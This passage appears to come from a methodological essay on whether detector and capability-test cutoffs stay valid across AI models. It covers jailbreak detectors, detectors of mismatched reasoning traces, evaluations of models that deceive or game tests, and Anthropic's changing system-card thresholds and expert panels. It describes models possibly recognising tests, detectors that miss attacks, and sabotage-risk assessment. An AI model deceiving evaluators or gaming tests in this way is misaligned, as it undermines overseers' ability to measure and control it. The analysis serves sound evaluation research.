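Bakker and Louizos measure sensitivity at the cutoff that gives a false-positive rate of exactly 10% on the new model, rather than at a cutoff carried over from another model. Finding this cutoff requires labelled negative cases from the new model. Their results show that a ranking can often transfer between models, but not whether a cutoff can.

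### Stable shares and stable rankings

Some researchers argue that their cutoffs transfer because the overall results look similar on different models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses detectors to find steps where a model's written reasoning doesn't match the answer it seems to have reached internally. The researchers set the cutoffs on 50 held-out examples and sorted the mismatches into five categories. They then compared a group of two models with a group of six built on Qwen2.5. No category's share of the mismatches differed by more than 3.4% between the groups.

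Similar shares are weak evidence that the detectors are equally sensitive in both groups. If a detector missed half of the mismatches of every kind in one group, the shares would stay the same. Li and colleagues also changed the cutoffs by up to 50% in each direction, and the largest difference only rose to 3.48%. They take this as a sign of robustness, but if such large changes barely affect the comparison, we can't use it to tell whether the original cutoffs were right. Averaging over groups also hides differences between individual models. The most common category made up 37% of mismatches in one model and 75% in another, and we can't tell from the shares alone whether the models or the detectors caused the difference.

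The detectors did fail on one model, Gemma 3 27B, which was in neither group. It compresses its output probabilities, which kept three of the five detectors from reaching their cutoffs, so all 5,880 of its mismatches landed in a single category. The smaller Gemma 3 12B, which the researchers had also kept out of the main analysis, gave normal-looking results with the same cutoffs. Checking the cutoffs on the 12B model would therefore have given a developer good reason to trust them on the 27B model, even though they don't work there.

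This study also lacks a firm reference standard. When three AI judges labelled 300 examples, their majority verdict matched the detectors' label only 24% of the time. Li and colleagues argue that fluent reasoning misled the judges, and point out that the judges labelled whole answers while the detectors label single steps. Both explanations could be true, but we can't use them to estimate how many mismatches the detectors miss.

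Rankings can be stable in the same uninformative way. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 1,052 invented situations that might lead them to deceive people or game a test. Another AI model checked each response for a list of warning signs, and the weighted share of signs present became a score from 0 to 1. A response counted as a detection if it scored above 0.3. The researchers say this cutoff came from "preliminary calibration", but don't say how many cases they used.

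Other figures in the paper show what a different cutoff would do. The share of responses with any warning sign at all is the detection rate at a cutoff of zero. The paper also gives the score that only the top 5% of each model's responses exceed. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Detection rate, cutoff 0.3 | Detection rate, cutoff 0 | Score exceeded by the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
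| GLM-5 | 14% | 26% | 0.714 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24% | 37% | 0.672 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 32% | 43% | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 74% | 0.940 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 67% | 0.886 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 74% | 0.965 |

The order of the 11 models hardly changes between the two cutoffs (rank correlation 0.94), but the rates change a lot, and GLM-5's nearly doubles. At high cutoffs, the order starts to change too. With a cutoff of 0.89, the detection rate would be at least 5% for Kimi-K2.5 and at most 5% for GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS-20B has a much higher rate than Kimi-K2.5 at a cutoff of 0.3. Kumarage and colleagues found no natural break in the scores at which to set a cutoff, and concluded that choosing one is a value judgement.

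A stable ranking also can't show whether the test works equally well on every model. The detection rate was 14% for GLM-5 and 71% for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. Kumarage and colleagues say the newer model may be better behaved or better at recognising a test. If it is better at recognising a test, the test is less sensitive on GLM-5, and either the cutoff of 0.3 is too high for that model or the score no longer works on it.

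Using more models to set a cutoff doesn't solve this problem if few of them are positive cases. One detector uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its cutoff came from 171 models, compared with Messenger's 14, but its sensitivity was estimated from only 11 positive cases. It detected 10 of them, which gives an exact 95% interval for sensitivity of about 59% to nearly 100%.

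### What new negative cases can repair

The most practical response to a new model or a new kind of prompt is to collect fresh negative cases and set the cutoff again. This works well for the false-positive rate, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with real users' prompts. Its effect on sensitivity depends on how positive cases score, which can't be measured from negative cases alone.

In the earlier example of two bell curves, every score rose by 10 points, and raising the cutoff from 110 to 120 brought sensitivity and specificity back to 84%. If only the negative cases' scores rise by 10 points, the same change restores specificity, but sensitivity drops to 50%. The new negative cases look identical in both situations, so collecting more of them won't help to tell the situations apart.

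The jailbreak detectors were in the second situation. Real users' harmless prompts scored higher than the curated ones, while the attack prompts stayed the same, so raising the cutoff to avoid flagging harmless prompts let more attacks through. The email detector's score measures copying, and many legitimate replies also copy, so no cutoff can reliably separate those replies from what the detector should flag.

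Recalibration also depends on the new cases being negative. Suppose a company collects 1,000 user messages, assumes they are all harmless and sets the cutoff so that 50 score above it. If 20 of those 50 are attacks and the other 980 messages are harmless, the true false-positive rate is 30 out of 980, or about 3%, instead of the intended 5%. The cutoff is then too high, and the detector misses more attacks than it would at 5%. This is a realistic worry because a program labeled one of the two sets of real prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues used.

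Adding new positive cases can restore a detector's sensitivity to an attack it misses, but sometimes reduces its sensitivity to others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's example prompts with attacks of the kind it kept missing, then reset the cutoff. On Llama 3, its sensitivity to that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average sensitivity to the other 11 kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered sensitivity to the targeted attack from 44% to 32% and average sensitivity to the others from 47% to 10%. Anyone who repairs a detector this way has to test it again on all the attacks it used to catch.

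For a dangerous-capability test, the nearest equivalent to fresh negative cases would be models from the new family that are too small to be dangerous. If they score unusually high or low for their size, the scale may have shifted. But the shift might be different for the largest model in the family, and small models can't show what score a dangerous one would get.

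## What happened to capability cutoffs as models improved

There is no set of models known to be dangerous, so the closest substitute for this kind of transfer study is one developer's record of applying many of the same cutoffs to successive models. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on its tests, with each major model, and several tests from the Claude Opus 4 card reappear in later ones.

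The purpose of the tests changed as models improved. Later models already had ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic mostly wanted to know whether a model had crossed either of two higher capability thresholds. One was the ability to substantially help a moderately well-resourced state weapons programme, and the other was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely.

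### The same tests on later models

The table tracks eight tests across three Anthropic system cards. The card for Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and those for Opus 4.6 and the less capable Sonnet 4.6 came out in February 2026.

| Test | Cutoff | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | More than 22.5 solved | 21 | 21.2 | 21.7 | Not crossed |
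| AI research tasks, second suite | 0.60 | 0.604 | 0.612 | Not reported | Crossed |
| Speeding up language-model training (first suite) | 4 times | 16.5 times | 34 times | 16.5 times | Crossed, then retired |
| Complex tests of a new compiler (first suite) | 90% | 69% | 66% | 67% | Not crossed, but retired |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% | 47.7% | 48.3% | 39.7% | Crossed before Opus 4, kept |
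| Two long virology tasks | 80% | 84.5%, 91% | 79%, 90% | 84%, 89% | Mostly crossed, kept |
| Six computational biology tasks | A minimum score on each | 3 reached | 6 reached | 3 reached | Crossed, then dropped |
| Critical failures in a virology trial, out of 18 | Fewer than 4.5, later fewer than 1.8 | 5.8 | 6.6 | Not run | Moved |

All three models scored just below the cutoff on the hard software problems. Sonnet 4.6 solved 48% of them on average. If half of the variation comes from differences between problems, as assumed earlier for Opus 4, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 59%, so its true success rate could easily be above 50%. The number of problems had also risen from 42 to 45 since Opus 4. If the new set is the old one plus three problems that Opus 4.6 never solved, then Opus 4.6 solved 50.6% of the original 42 and would have crossed the old cutoff. Crossing it would have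 had little effect, because Anthropic had already met the security standard tied to the test.

Opus 4.5 crossed most of the cutoffs for AI research. Anthropic had deliberately set the second suite's cutoff low, so that a score below 0.60 would rule out the higher threshold and a score above it would only call for a closer look. Three months later, Anthropic decided to retire the first suite. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it did not release for general use, Anthropic wrote that this model and the ones just before it had beaten top human performance on every task in the first suite. The earlier cards don't quite support this claim, since Opus 4.6 missed the cutoff on the complex compiler tests and on the hardest version of a forecasting task. If anything, that makes the decision to retire the whole suite look better, because Anthropic didn't keep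 only the tasks its models still failed.

Some scores depended heavily on the tools that evaluators gave the model. When asked to make low-level code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved at best a 190-fold speedup with the usual tools, but a 427-fold speedup with experimental ones. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work, so the model reached that mark only with the experimental tools.

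Opus 4.6 was the first model to reach the minimum score on all six computational biology tasks. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the test because of concerns about how it had specified and scored the tasks. It added that the tests it was dropping had played only a very limited role in earlier assessments. But this was the one test Anthropic singled out when it concluded that Sonnet 4.6 was below the weapons threshold. If the scoring was faulty, Sonnet 4.6's negative result was no more reliable than Opus 4.6's positive one.

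Newer models haven't done better than older ones on the first of the long virology tasks. Sonnet 4.5 scored 89%, Opus 4.5 84.5%, Opus 4.6 79% and Mythos Preview 81%, which is what one would expect from a saturated test. Mythos Preview also did worse than Opus 4.6 on the only biological test where no model has succeeded reliably, which involves designing DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. When a more capable model scores lower on a rule-out test, poor elicitation is at least as likely to be the cause as a real lack of ability.

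### A cutoff that moved before a model reached it

The clearest case of a changed cutoff comes from a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training use a model to help them write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders check each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure. For the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two cutoffs in advance: an average score more than twice the control group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. It would treat meeting either one as an important sign of growing capability.

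People using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group, just below the cutoff of 2, and averaged 5.8 critical failures. The two groups had only ten and eleven people. If individual scores typically varied by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% interval for the ratio would be roughly 1.5 to 2.6, too wide to show whether the true ratio was above or below the cutoff. Six months earlier, Anthropic had decided that a ratio 10% below its cutoff was too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards on Opus 4. This time the ratio was 1.5% below the cutoff, and Anthropic kept the same safeguards. However, the Opus 4.5 test was for a higher capability threshold, and Anthropic argued that the protocols still contained errors that would make them fail. It also called its cutoffs highly conservative and said it might change them.

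In the next card, Anthropic no longer listed the twofold ratio, and it lowered the other cutoff from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8 after "further analysis and consultation with experts". The lower cutoff made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 critical failures, but it did for the next model in the series, Mythos Preview. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the model working alone averaged 4.0 over five runs. Both results would have crossed the original cutoff, but not the new one.

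The 1.8 cutoff was prespecified for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had published it about two months earlier. But Anthropic knew that the average had fallen from 9.6 with Sonnet 3.7 to 8.4 with Opus 4 and 5.8 with Opus 4.5, so it could have guessed that a later model would soon get below 4.5. A dated record is good evidence that a developer set a cutoff before seeing a result, but the developer may still have had some idea of what the result would be.

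There was a good reason for the change, which Anthropic had hinted at in November. A group could cross the old cutoff while producing almost no protocols that might work. If each of the 18 points fails independently, an average of 4.5 failures means that only about one protocol in 180 has none (0.75¹⁸). With an average of 1.8, about one in seven has none (0.9¹⁸). But the new cutoff gives much less warning. A group averaging 2.0 failures would not cross it, although about one protocol in eight would have no critical failures.

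The trials also differed in length. Participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5, and three with each of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. People probably make fewer mistakes when they have more time, so the shorter trial could be why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than Opus 4.5. Applying the same cutoff to later models requires keeping the trial length the same.

### What version 3 of the policy changed

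On 24 February 2026, a week after the Sonnet 4.6 card, Anthropic replaced the policy behind these tests. GovAI, an AI governance research group, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in the policy's first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has capability thresholds, but Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. Anthropic asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low, and promises to report on the risks of its own models every three to six months. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment, and says third parties would ideally decide which arguments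 are adequate. The news article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* links the change to what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic had hoped that predefined thresholds would be clear enough for the whole industry to act on, but they were not.

Anthropic kept numeric cutoffs in the Mythos Preview card, the first under its new policy, but calls them "benchmarks of notable capability" and puts less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out". Several have the same values as before, including 22.1% for the virology questions and 1.8 critical failures for the trial. A score below one of these benchmarks is now one piece of evidence among several and no longer rules out a capability by itself.

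Anthropic also changed its capability thresholds. The AI research threshold used to be whether a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It is now whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. A separate threshold covers models that have the opportunity to commit serious sabotage, and Anthropic believes several of its past models would meet it.

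The new research threshold soon had the same problem as before. Anthropic reasoned that it could rule out a dramatic AI-driven speedup if its models weren't improving any faster than before. But Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, so this check could not rule out such a speedup. Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research and judged the model to be below the threshold, with less confidence than before.

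The wording of the threshold for novel weapons caused trouble. It covers models that can "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than any past catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already give significant help, because they make such people more productive. It says it meant much greater help, like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text.

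In the card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also judged the model to be below the threshold, though it said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". By Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was describing the threshold as the ability to functionally replace rare expert talent. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions since February. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the threshold itself changed when the wording did.

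### Small panels, small trials and a staff survey

Capability assessments now rely mostly on human judgement, often from very few people. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and assess what they receive. In one such exercise with Opus 4.5, Anthropic worked with a single expert for two days. The expert found some of the model's ideas for enhanced biological threats credible, which had not happened with earlier models. Anthropic called this a preliminary warning sign.

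The Mythos Preview panel had more than a dozen experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it matched a world-leading expert. Anthropic decided that it would take the novel-weapons threshold seriously if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. None gave a 4, and the median was 2. If there were 13 experts and they judged independently, the exact 95% interval for the share of such experts who would give a 4 runs from 0% to 25%. The top of that interval is below a third, so the panel was just about large enough to test the one-third benchmark.

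Only two experts assessed chemical weapons, but the benchmark requires at least three ratings of 4. A model that gave world-class help with chemical weapons but not with biological ones could therefore never have reached the benchmark.

Three experts assessed Mythos 5.1 on chemical weapons. Even if all three considered a model safe, the share of similar experts who would disagree could be anywhere from 0% to 71% (exact 95% interval). Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold for novel weapons. But they objected that the verdict depended too much on perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had not indicated that it asked any outside organisation to check its chemical and biological assessment.

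The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated Mythos Preview on a test of designing RNA sequences, because they estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. This test, one of the few newer automated ones, compares models with 57 specialists. Mythos Preview's average score put it in the top quarter, which met the lower of two benchmarks. To reach the higher one, a model has to beat the best specialist on average. That is a demanding standard for counting a model as dangerous, since one as good as the second-best specialist would not meet it.

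Trials with volunteers test more directly whether a model helps people cause harm, but they are just as small. Ten biologists spent up to 16 hours each using Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe, and graders judged that no plan was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. If one in ten such people could succeed with the model's help, a trial of ten would still produce no successes 35% of the time.

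To judge whether Opus 4.5 had reached the threshold for AI research, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude for coding. It decided beforehand that the model would be below the threshold if fewer than half thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None thought it could, and the median estimate was twofold.

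The Opus 4.6 survey had 16 participants from a wider range of jobs and no cutoff set in advance. Two said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher in their field, and three said it probably could within three months, with better tools. Anthropic then contacted those five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with that judgment. All five either had been using an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as zero out of 16.

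Anthropic followed up only with the people who had said yes. The corrections may all be right, but some of the 11 who said no may also have misunderstood the question. The follow-up changed the count from five out of 16 (exact 95% interval 11% to 59%) to zero out of 16 (0% to 21%), which made the evidence look much stronger than it was. It probably didn't change the verdict, since five out of 16 is already below the previous survey's cutoff of one half.

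Anthropic has judged some models by comparing them with earlier ones. It ran only automated tests on Sonnet 4.6 and gave it the same safeguards as Opus 4.6 because it scored the same or lower on most of them, though it scored higher on a few, including the hard software problems. Anthropic later judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. That conclusion is only as reliable as the verdict on Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

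### Early warning or little assurance?

Critics such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt say that capability tests now give little assurance. The defence is that models are supposed to cross a rule-out cutoff well before they become dangerous. In the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic explains that crossing a cutoff means the test can no longer rule out the capability, not that the model has it.

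Crossing a cutoff should make a developer more worried, even if the test also flags many harmless models. Suppose a test flags 95% of dangerous models and half of the harmless ones. A positive result then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. If the chance of danger was 10% before the test, it is now about 17%. The developer has also lost the reassurance that a negative result would have given, and has to get it from somewhere else.

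The defence holds up well for AI research, where uncertainty led Anthropic to take more precautions. When its models reached the cutoffs, Anthropic prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its policy required such a report only for models over the threshold. The security measures for that threshold were already in place. Anthropic had acted similarly with Opus 4, adding safeguards without proof that the model needed them.

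It holds up less well for biological weapons. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic wrote that its automated tests for the higher threshold were largely saturated and no longer useful for ruling it out. The safeguards stayed at ASL-3, and the decision rested mainly on expert red-teaming and small trials, including the one whose cutoff had just moved. One possible reason for the difference is that the extra precaution for AI research was mostly a written report, while a positive verdict for weapons under the old policy could have meant a pause if Anthropic didn't have strong enough safeguards ready. There is no evidence that this influenced the verdict, but it is a good reason to have outsiders check the decision.

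The critics are right about most of the automated tests, but the human evidence is still useful. The best protocol anyone wrote with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and experts who worked with the model complained of over-engineered plans and misplaced confidence. These are signs that it fell short of replacing a leading specialist, but such signs are getting weaker, as Anthropic said about Mythos 5.

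It is harder to tell whether the same thing has happened to cutoffs at OpenAI and Google, because both companies state their capability thresholds in words. Google's framework does let the company move an alert threshold once a model has reached it. OpenAI's verdict on Astra at least shows that a developer can conclude that a model has reached the highest level on its scale.

We can tell from Anthropic's record that models crossed cutoffs, but not how many of its verdicts were wrong. Anthropic judged seven models, from Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5.1, to be below whichever higher weapons threshold applied at the time. Because all seven belong to one family, they amount to about 1.2 independent cases at the illustrative correlation of 0.8 used earlier. The verdicts also have no reference standard to be compared with. If one of the seven could have helped a state programme build a new weapon, but nobody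 has used it that way, the published record would look the same.
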